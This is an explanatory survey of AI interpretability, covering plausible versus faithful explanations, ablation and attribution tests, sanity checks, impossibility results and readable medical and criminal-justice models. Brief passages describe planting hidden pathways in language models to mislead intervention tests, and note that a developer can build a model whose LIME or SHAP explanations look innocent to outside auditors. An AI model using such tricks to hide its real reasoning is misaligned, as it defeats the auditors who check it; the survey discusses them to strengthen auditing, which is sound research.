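# Verifiable transparency in AI and the limits of post-hoc explanation

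## What makes an explanation of an AI system checkable

Interpretability, or explainability, is the study of why AI models give particular outputs. Some researchers build models whose reasoning a person can inspect directly. Others train an opaque model first, then use a separate method to explain it. Either approach can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong, so much of the field's research is about how someone other than the developer could check whether an explanation is true.

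### The parts of a network

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the ones the developer wants, and the weights are then normally fixed. A simple model may have ten weights, few enough for a person to read, but a neural network has millions or billions. The network is made of small units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with each input even though the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but the printout doesn't include their meanings.

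Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer uses the current vector and information from other positions to compute an update, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit for a token y as ℓ(y) = h · W(y), where h is the final vector and W(y) is the row of weights for that token. In a yes-or-no decision, the logit is the log-odds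 of "yes", and zero means even chances.

### Explaining afterwards and building it in

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A model is interpretable by design if the parts it shows to people are parts it computes with. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the displayed parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A medical risk score that a doctor adds up from a table meets this test, because the points are the whole calculation. A paragraph that a second program writes about a network's decision does not, because deleting it leaves the decision unchanged.

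Some designs are harder to classify. Developers who route a prediction through named concepts often add a side channel for information the concepts miss, because the model is less accurate without it. Gao and colleagues still count these models as interpretable by design, with some loss of fidelity. That classification is generous, because a model can include the concepts in its computation and still rely mostly on the side channel.

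Knowing that a component is part of a model's computation does not establish what the component means. Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining opaque models on the grounds that models readable from the start are more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that such readability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They give the example of attention, which a transformer uses to weigh other positions in the text. Attention weights are part of the computation, and researchers had treated them as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected why the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations from readable models to face the same tests as post-hoc explanations.

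### Convincing and true

The same paper distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation at all.

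Asking users does not help here. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Usefulness is therefore a separate quality, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, evaluates it alongside the other two. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

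An explanation can be convincing, fit all the records and still be false. A hypothetical lender's model computes the log-odds of refusal as 0.1 × debt − 3, with amounts in thousands of dollars, and refuses anyone who scores above zero. The application form also asks for income, but the model ignores it. In the lender's records, debt always equals 65 minus income, so poorer applicants owe more. An applicant who earns $25,000 and owes $40,000 scores +1 and is refused. To explain the refusal, an analyst fits a simple formula to the model's past scores and finds that 3.5 − 0.1 × income reproduces every one. The refusal letter then blames low income, even though the model used only debt.

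Raising the income from 25 to 60 while holding the debt at 40 leaves the score at +1. Cutting the debt to 20 while keeping the income at 25 lowers the score to −1, and the loan is approved. An applicant who believed the letter and found a better-paid job, but had the same debts, would therefore be refused again. The letter is easy to believe because most people expect lenders to care about income.

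*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about models by the claims it can support. Observations, such as records alone, establish only associations. Interventions support claims about what an edit does, on average, over the inputs tested. Claims about what a particular output would have been under an edit nobody made are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

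### Testing by taking things away

The basic intervention is ablation: switch off or replace part of an input or a model and see what changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two standard tests on it. Their benchmark covers seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Overlap between a model's chosen passages and the human ones measures plausibility, so for faithfulness they scored something else. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer on input x, and r for the words that the explanation picks out:

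- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x with r removed), where higher is better
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), where lower is better

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights the words "a delight". Given only those two words, the classifier still gives 0.93, so the sufficiency score is 0.02, which is very good. Deleting them lowers the probability only to 0.90, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.05, which is poor. Both scores can be correct, since the rest of the review may be just as positive.

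A stricter test is to predict the effect of an intervention before making it. The income formula predicts that raising income from 25 to 60 will lower the applicant's score by 3.5, but the true change is zero. Agreement between predicted and actual effects, within a stated tolerance, is one of the five formal conditions that Madsen and colleagues at the developer Guide Labs set for their own language model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case with a translation system that gets gender wrong. The system might use profession as a stand-in for gender, or it might use gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and researchers can tell them apart only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

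### Replacement values the model has never met

Tests that use unfamiliar inputs can be misleading, though. The test of the loan letter used an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40, who matches no one in the lender's records. This does not matter for a one-line formula, but a neural network may respond almost arbitrarily to an input unlike anything in its training. A drop in the score could then be due mostly to the strangeness of the input, not the missing information.

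In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the example of a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. If we measure each word's importance by replacing it with a special "mask" token, every comparison depends on the model's output for that token, which never occurred in the training examples. That output, and therefore the explanation, reflects the random starting weights and the training settings.

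To fix this, they also trained models on the altered inputs, adding a copy of each example with most of its words removed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but faithfulness scores changed far more. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, they sampled many candidate explanations for each input and kept the best-scoring one. The average sufficiency score, where lower is better, was −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for the retrained ones. The ordinary models had looked much easier to explain than they were, because a search can easily find an odd fragment of text that makes a model fully confident if it hasn't been trained on such fragments.

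Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) took the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They hid anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, then ran a statistical check that the masked test inputs resembled the data the model was trained on. An auditor who receives an ordinary model cannot use this method without retraining the model, which changes what is being audited.

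The same problem arises inside a network. Researchers often copy an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes as expected. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a geometric example to show why the resulting activations may be unnatural. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found that three popular methods produce such unnatural activations. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others can activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that does not operate on those inputs.

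Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran 1.4 million interventions. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", they used an optimiser to search for edits that flipped the answer. With the more detectable kinds of pathway in place, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting such edits on this task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of a hidden route. This is only partly reassuring, because the detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range, and in an unmodified Qwen model about 30 per cent of successful edits in one restricted search, on a grammar task, looked suspicious.

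One safeguard is to replace an activation with values that the model actually produces on other inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this standard was much harder to meet than the common shortcut of substituting the average value, and it uses the average instead.

### Why the criteria disagree

Even with good replacement values, two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a toy model that has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign importance values to the inputs, and each does best on a different test.

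| Two inputs ranked highest | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only these two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when these two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of important features does not specify what is being claimed about them. The claim might be that the output depends on these features, that they are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict the effect of removing each one. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim is meant.

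A US lender that refuses an applicant must send them a notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose them. The procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. The notice then lists the factors with the largest averages.

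Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Averaging assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and both faults are therefore assigned zero effect.

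Shanklin and colleagues leave that choice open, but they think the law's purposes favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The bank researchers' illustration instead used a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Faithfulness is still not a matter of taste, since income in the debt-only loan model fails all three tests in the table. But a developer's report that an explanation is "faithful" is incomplete unless it names the test.

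### Four questions for any system

1. What is shown? It may be a score for each input, a named concept, a group of neurons, a page of written reasoning or a formal proof, and evidence for one of these does not carry over to another.

2. Does the model use it? Information can be present in a network, or correlated with its output, without playing any part in the computation. Only a change to the thing itself can tell.

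3. What test could refute the account? *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this as a condition of independence: a check that would accept almost any explanation is no check. A method that gives the same explanation after somebody has scrambled the model's weights fails at once.

4. What is left out? Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to depart from the model somewhere, since it is an approximation, and would grade faithfulness by degree and by type of input. It helps when the gap has a number. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs write each logit as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, and require the developer to report the remainder.

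## Feature-importance scores for opaque models

A feature attribution gives each input to a model a score for how much it contributed to one output. The inputs might be pixels, words or the entries on a loan form. Developers compute the scores after training, and some methods work on any model. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), no true set of scores exists to compare them with, so researchers have had to test the methods indirectly, with mixed results.

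### Calculating the scores

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's decision. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version that needs only one backward pass through the network. If S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "dog" on image x, the importance of pixel i is the gradient:

∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's output score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Raw gradient maps are speckled, so researchers have developed variants. Guided backpropagation throws away negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it averages the gradient over each channel of that layer, adds up the channels using those averages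 as weights, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies by the difference between the two.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described it as fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input:

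1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts removed, and run the model f on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Find the linear formula g, using at most K of the parts, that makes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

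The scores are the coefficients of the linear formula g. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that these scores cannot explain everything. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible, and if the model is very non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings, the Shapley value, and applied it to a model's inputs. They called the result SHAP. Let v(A) be the output expected when only the inputs in the set A are known. With M inputs, the score of input i is:

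φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M!] × [v(A and i) − v(A)]

The sum runs over every set A of inputs that excludes i. Like the Wells Fargo procedure for refusal notices, it averages the effect of input i over every order in which the inputs could appear. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its base value, the output expected when no inputs are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores meet three conditions: the scores add up to this difference, absent inputs get zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The exact calculation can involve 2^M combinations for M inputs, so software usually samples them. Common shortcuts also fill in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones, which can produce combinations absent from the model's training data.

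Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If x₁ is changed from 0 to 1 first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and changing x₂ afterward adds nothing. If x₂ is changed first, the contributions are reversed. The Shapley value of x₁ averages its contributions over the two orders, so φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5, and φ₂ is the same. Yet resetting either feature alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other feature is still 1.

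The other methods give different scores for the same case. A smooth version of the model is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and its gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs. For LIME, suppose that all four combinations appear equally often and that a copy's weight halves with each input removed. The best-fitting formula is 4/9 + x₁/3 + x₂/3, so each input scores one third. All three methods give correct scores, but they measure different things. The gradient describes tiny changes near (1, 1), SHAP divides the whole rise from (0, 0) between the inputs, and LIME summarises the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood whose size the user chose. A bar chart labelled "importance" does not show which of these was measured.

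### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained weights remained. They also randomized single layers and left the rest unchanged. Their largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier, which they randomized in 17 stages. The smaller ones classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

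The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when positive and negative scores were kept apart, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

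In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. But guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, and integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the digit's outline, so an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

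Feature-importance maps can look plausible partly because they preserve the shapes in the input image. If we multiply a picture of a digit by random noise, the result still looks like the digit, because the background pixels are zero. Guided backpropagation maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model or training data.

Later researchers disputed the tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite work showing that integrated gradients passes if the comparison accounts for signs, which is consistent with the fall to zero in Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A picture of one centred digit contains only one thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one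 may both correctly produce a map of the digit. They therefore made pictures that paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, and it did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

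Binder and colleagues also found that a common measure of similarity between maps gives an excellent score to a method that produces random speckle, since its maps never resemble one another. The test scrambles the model's layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation beat both the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

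Neither group of critics defends maps that are independent of the network. Their results undermine the use of scrambling tests to rank methods, and passing such a test means little if noise can also pass. A failure is still a warning, though the cause may be the images rather than the method.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature-importance tools at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when the raw numbers differed, because those are on different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal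 in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the word at fewer than one in ten of the top 11 ranks. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

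Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, while the other two multiply that sensitivity by the input's value or its distance from a baseline.

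Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a match with the participant's own intuition (32 per cent), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The study's much-quoted finding that 86 per cent lacked a principled approach is based on the first two groups, which make up 12 of these 14 people.

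*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that feature-importance methods disagree less. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely mainly on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore change when the developer retrains, while keeping the ranking fixed would make it wrong about some of the models. Ranking the two inputs as tied avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

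### An impossibility theorem

People usually want to act on these scores. A borrower wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a model relies on a watermark in its X-rays. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two common properties can do no better than random guessing at such questions. The first property, completeness, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. The second, linearity, means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

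The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary over a range around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a variety of straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

An example with one input, x, shows why the scores fail. The baseline is x = 0 and the present value is x = 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each model. But a small increase in x from its present value raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any two local behaviours a user wants to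 tell apart, there are models that have those behaviours and receive identical scores.

This is a worst-case result, and training on real data might not produce such models. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked how well feature-importance scores could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

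Despite the theorem, all these methods work if the model is linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test the change they care about directly. Suppose we want to know whether 5 per cent changes to ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot jump too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this would not work for a whole image.

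### Where the scores are still useful

SHAP scores can be defended as answers to a narrower question than the one users ask. Lundberg and Lee present them as a way to account for the difference between the base value and the output. In the "x₁ or x₂" example, 0.5 each is a fair way to share the credit for the rise from 0 to 1, and it misleads only when someone reads it as the effect of changing x₁. This defence is sound, but people seldom need to share out credit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's result, which is the inference the theorem rules out.

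Feature-importance scores can still point to features worth investigating. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without and then with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the shift may have come from asking the same students twice.

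In one experiment, a classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy, but only 57 per cent on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose words to delete, taking 3.6 minutes each on average. New workers then did the same for the retrained classifiers, and after three rounds the classifiers did much better on the web pages. Mistakes in the explanations matter less here, because developers can check each suggestion by removing the words and retraining. Outside auditors have to be more careful, because a developer can build a model so that its LIME or SHAP explanations look innocent.

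Recent measurements of faithfulness vary widely with the model and the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures it with a rank correlation on which random scores get about zero. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71, but on wine quality they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of turning those features up or down. The correlation for importance was a modest 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effects. The weights of a simple linear classifier did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

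Training can also change how faithful the scores are without affecting accuracy. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, added a penalty against stereotyping while training a classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier's accuracy and measured fairness stayed the same, but in all five training runs, the words SHAP ranked highest became less able to reproduce the prediction on their own. A penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A good faithfulness result for SHAP on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if only a small part of their training differs.

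### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to understand the phenomenon it predicts. If a network detects a disease accurately, for example, its saliency maps might reveal signs that doctors have missed. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference would fail even if the explanation were perfect. Accuracy means the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes in the world.

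One set of networks detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the left and right markers that technicians place on X-rays. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches, so the maps were faithful to what the networks used. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

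More data exposed that mistake, but it cannot expose every mistake of this kind. Suppose that technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions on every available image as one that relies on signs of the disease. To tell them apart, researchers would have to alter images or find a ward where technicians position everyone alike. Both approaches require some prior knowledge of the disease and how hospitals photograph it, which researchers cannot get from measuring accuracy or faithfulness.

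Oh and Jin then consider a model that is right about every possible input and uses no false cues. A lamp that lights when either of two switches is on can illustrate the problem. One program checks the left switch and checks the right one only if the left is off. Another does the reverse. Both predict the lamp perfectly, but faithful explanations of them would describe different procedures, and the lamp's wiring may follow neither. A faithful explanation of a scientist's model will be true of the world if the model happens to match the real mechanism, but the scientist would have had equally good evidence for a false explanation.

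One reply is to build known causes and effects into the model. Oh and Jin agree that an explanation could then describe the real mechanism, but only because the scientists had put that structure there, and only down to the level of detail they specified. They still think faithful explanations of accurate models can provide hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. To be worth taking seriously, though, a hypothesis has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or at least be testable by experiment on the phenomenon itself.

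## Small readable models for medical and criminal-justice risk

Some models, such as the risk scores that doctors add up from a table, are small enough for a person to read in full, so they don't need a separate explanation from a method such as LIME or SHAP. Newer readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data. There is weaker evidence that people make better decisions when they use readable models.

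### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large healthcare project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment there lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive.

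The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma pattern in the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma column. They still decided not to use the network on patients, because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it contained. They chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, instead.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature:

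g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log-odds, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The optional last sum contains terms for pairs of features, which a researcher can draw as heatmaps. The training program fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

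The height of each feature's curve at a patient's value is the amount the feature adds to the log-odds of death. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk. Age subtracts about 0.25 for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those over 85, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with that fever has log-odds of at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30 per cent or more.

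Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, and its graph shows lower risk for "yes". An analyst can set the term to zero or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each feature's graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. Removing the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, though, because the graphs for other features in the data, such as wheezing, could capture part of the same pattern.

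The curves also exposed problems the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk on this work, the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well, without anyone knowing. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. The database apparently used zero for "normal".

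Whether the asthma curve is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

Caruana and colleagues compared the model with random forests and boosted trees, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. They also tested all the methods on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The scores below are AUCs. For pneumonia, the AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

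| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models did at least as well as the opaque ones on pneumonia, and the version with pairs practically tied with boosted trees on the larger task. But the table leaves out the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, slightly more than the additive model's margin of 0.014.

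The hospital-return model has 4,456 terms, too many to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much each one raised a given patient's risk. For one high-risk patient, the top six terms were all drugs used in cancer treatment, and together they added more than 1.5 to the log-odds. A doctor can check one prediction this way, but finding another problem like the asthma one among thousands of curves would be much harder.

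Many developers now build such models as explainable boosting machines, which came from Microsoft Research. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes their training as a combination of cyclic boosting and bagging. The program starts with a flat curve for each feature. It fits a small decision tree to the current errors using one feature, adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through them all many times. Bagging repeats this process on random samples of the data and averages the results. Because each tree uses only one feature, the thousands of trees add up to one curve per feature.

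### A three-rule list for predicting reoffending

US courts use a score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, calculates it from more than 130 survey answers, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the person has moved in the past year. The score runs from 1 to 10, and the formula is a trade secret.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether an open model could do as well. Their program, CORELS, produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

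1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

R = ℓ + λK

where ℓ is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final default, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct more than 0.5 per cent of the cases to be worth adding.

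Trying every list is impractical because there are roughly 25 billion ways to arrange five of the program's approximately 122 conditions in order. CORELS instead builds lists from the top down, using a method called branch and bound. The first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. The mistakes so far plus the penalty for the rules used are therefore the minimum total for every list that begins with those rules.

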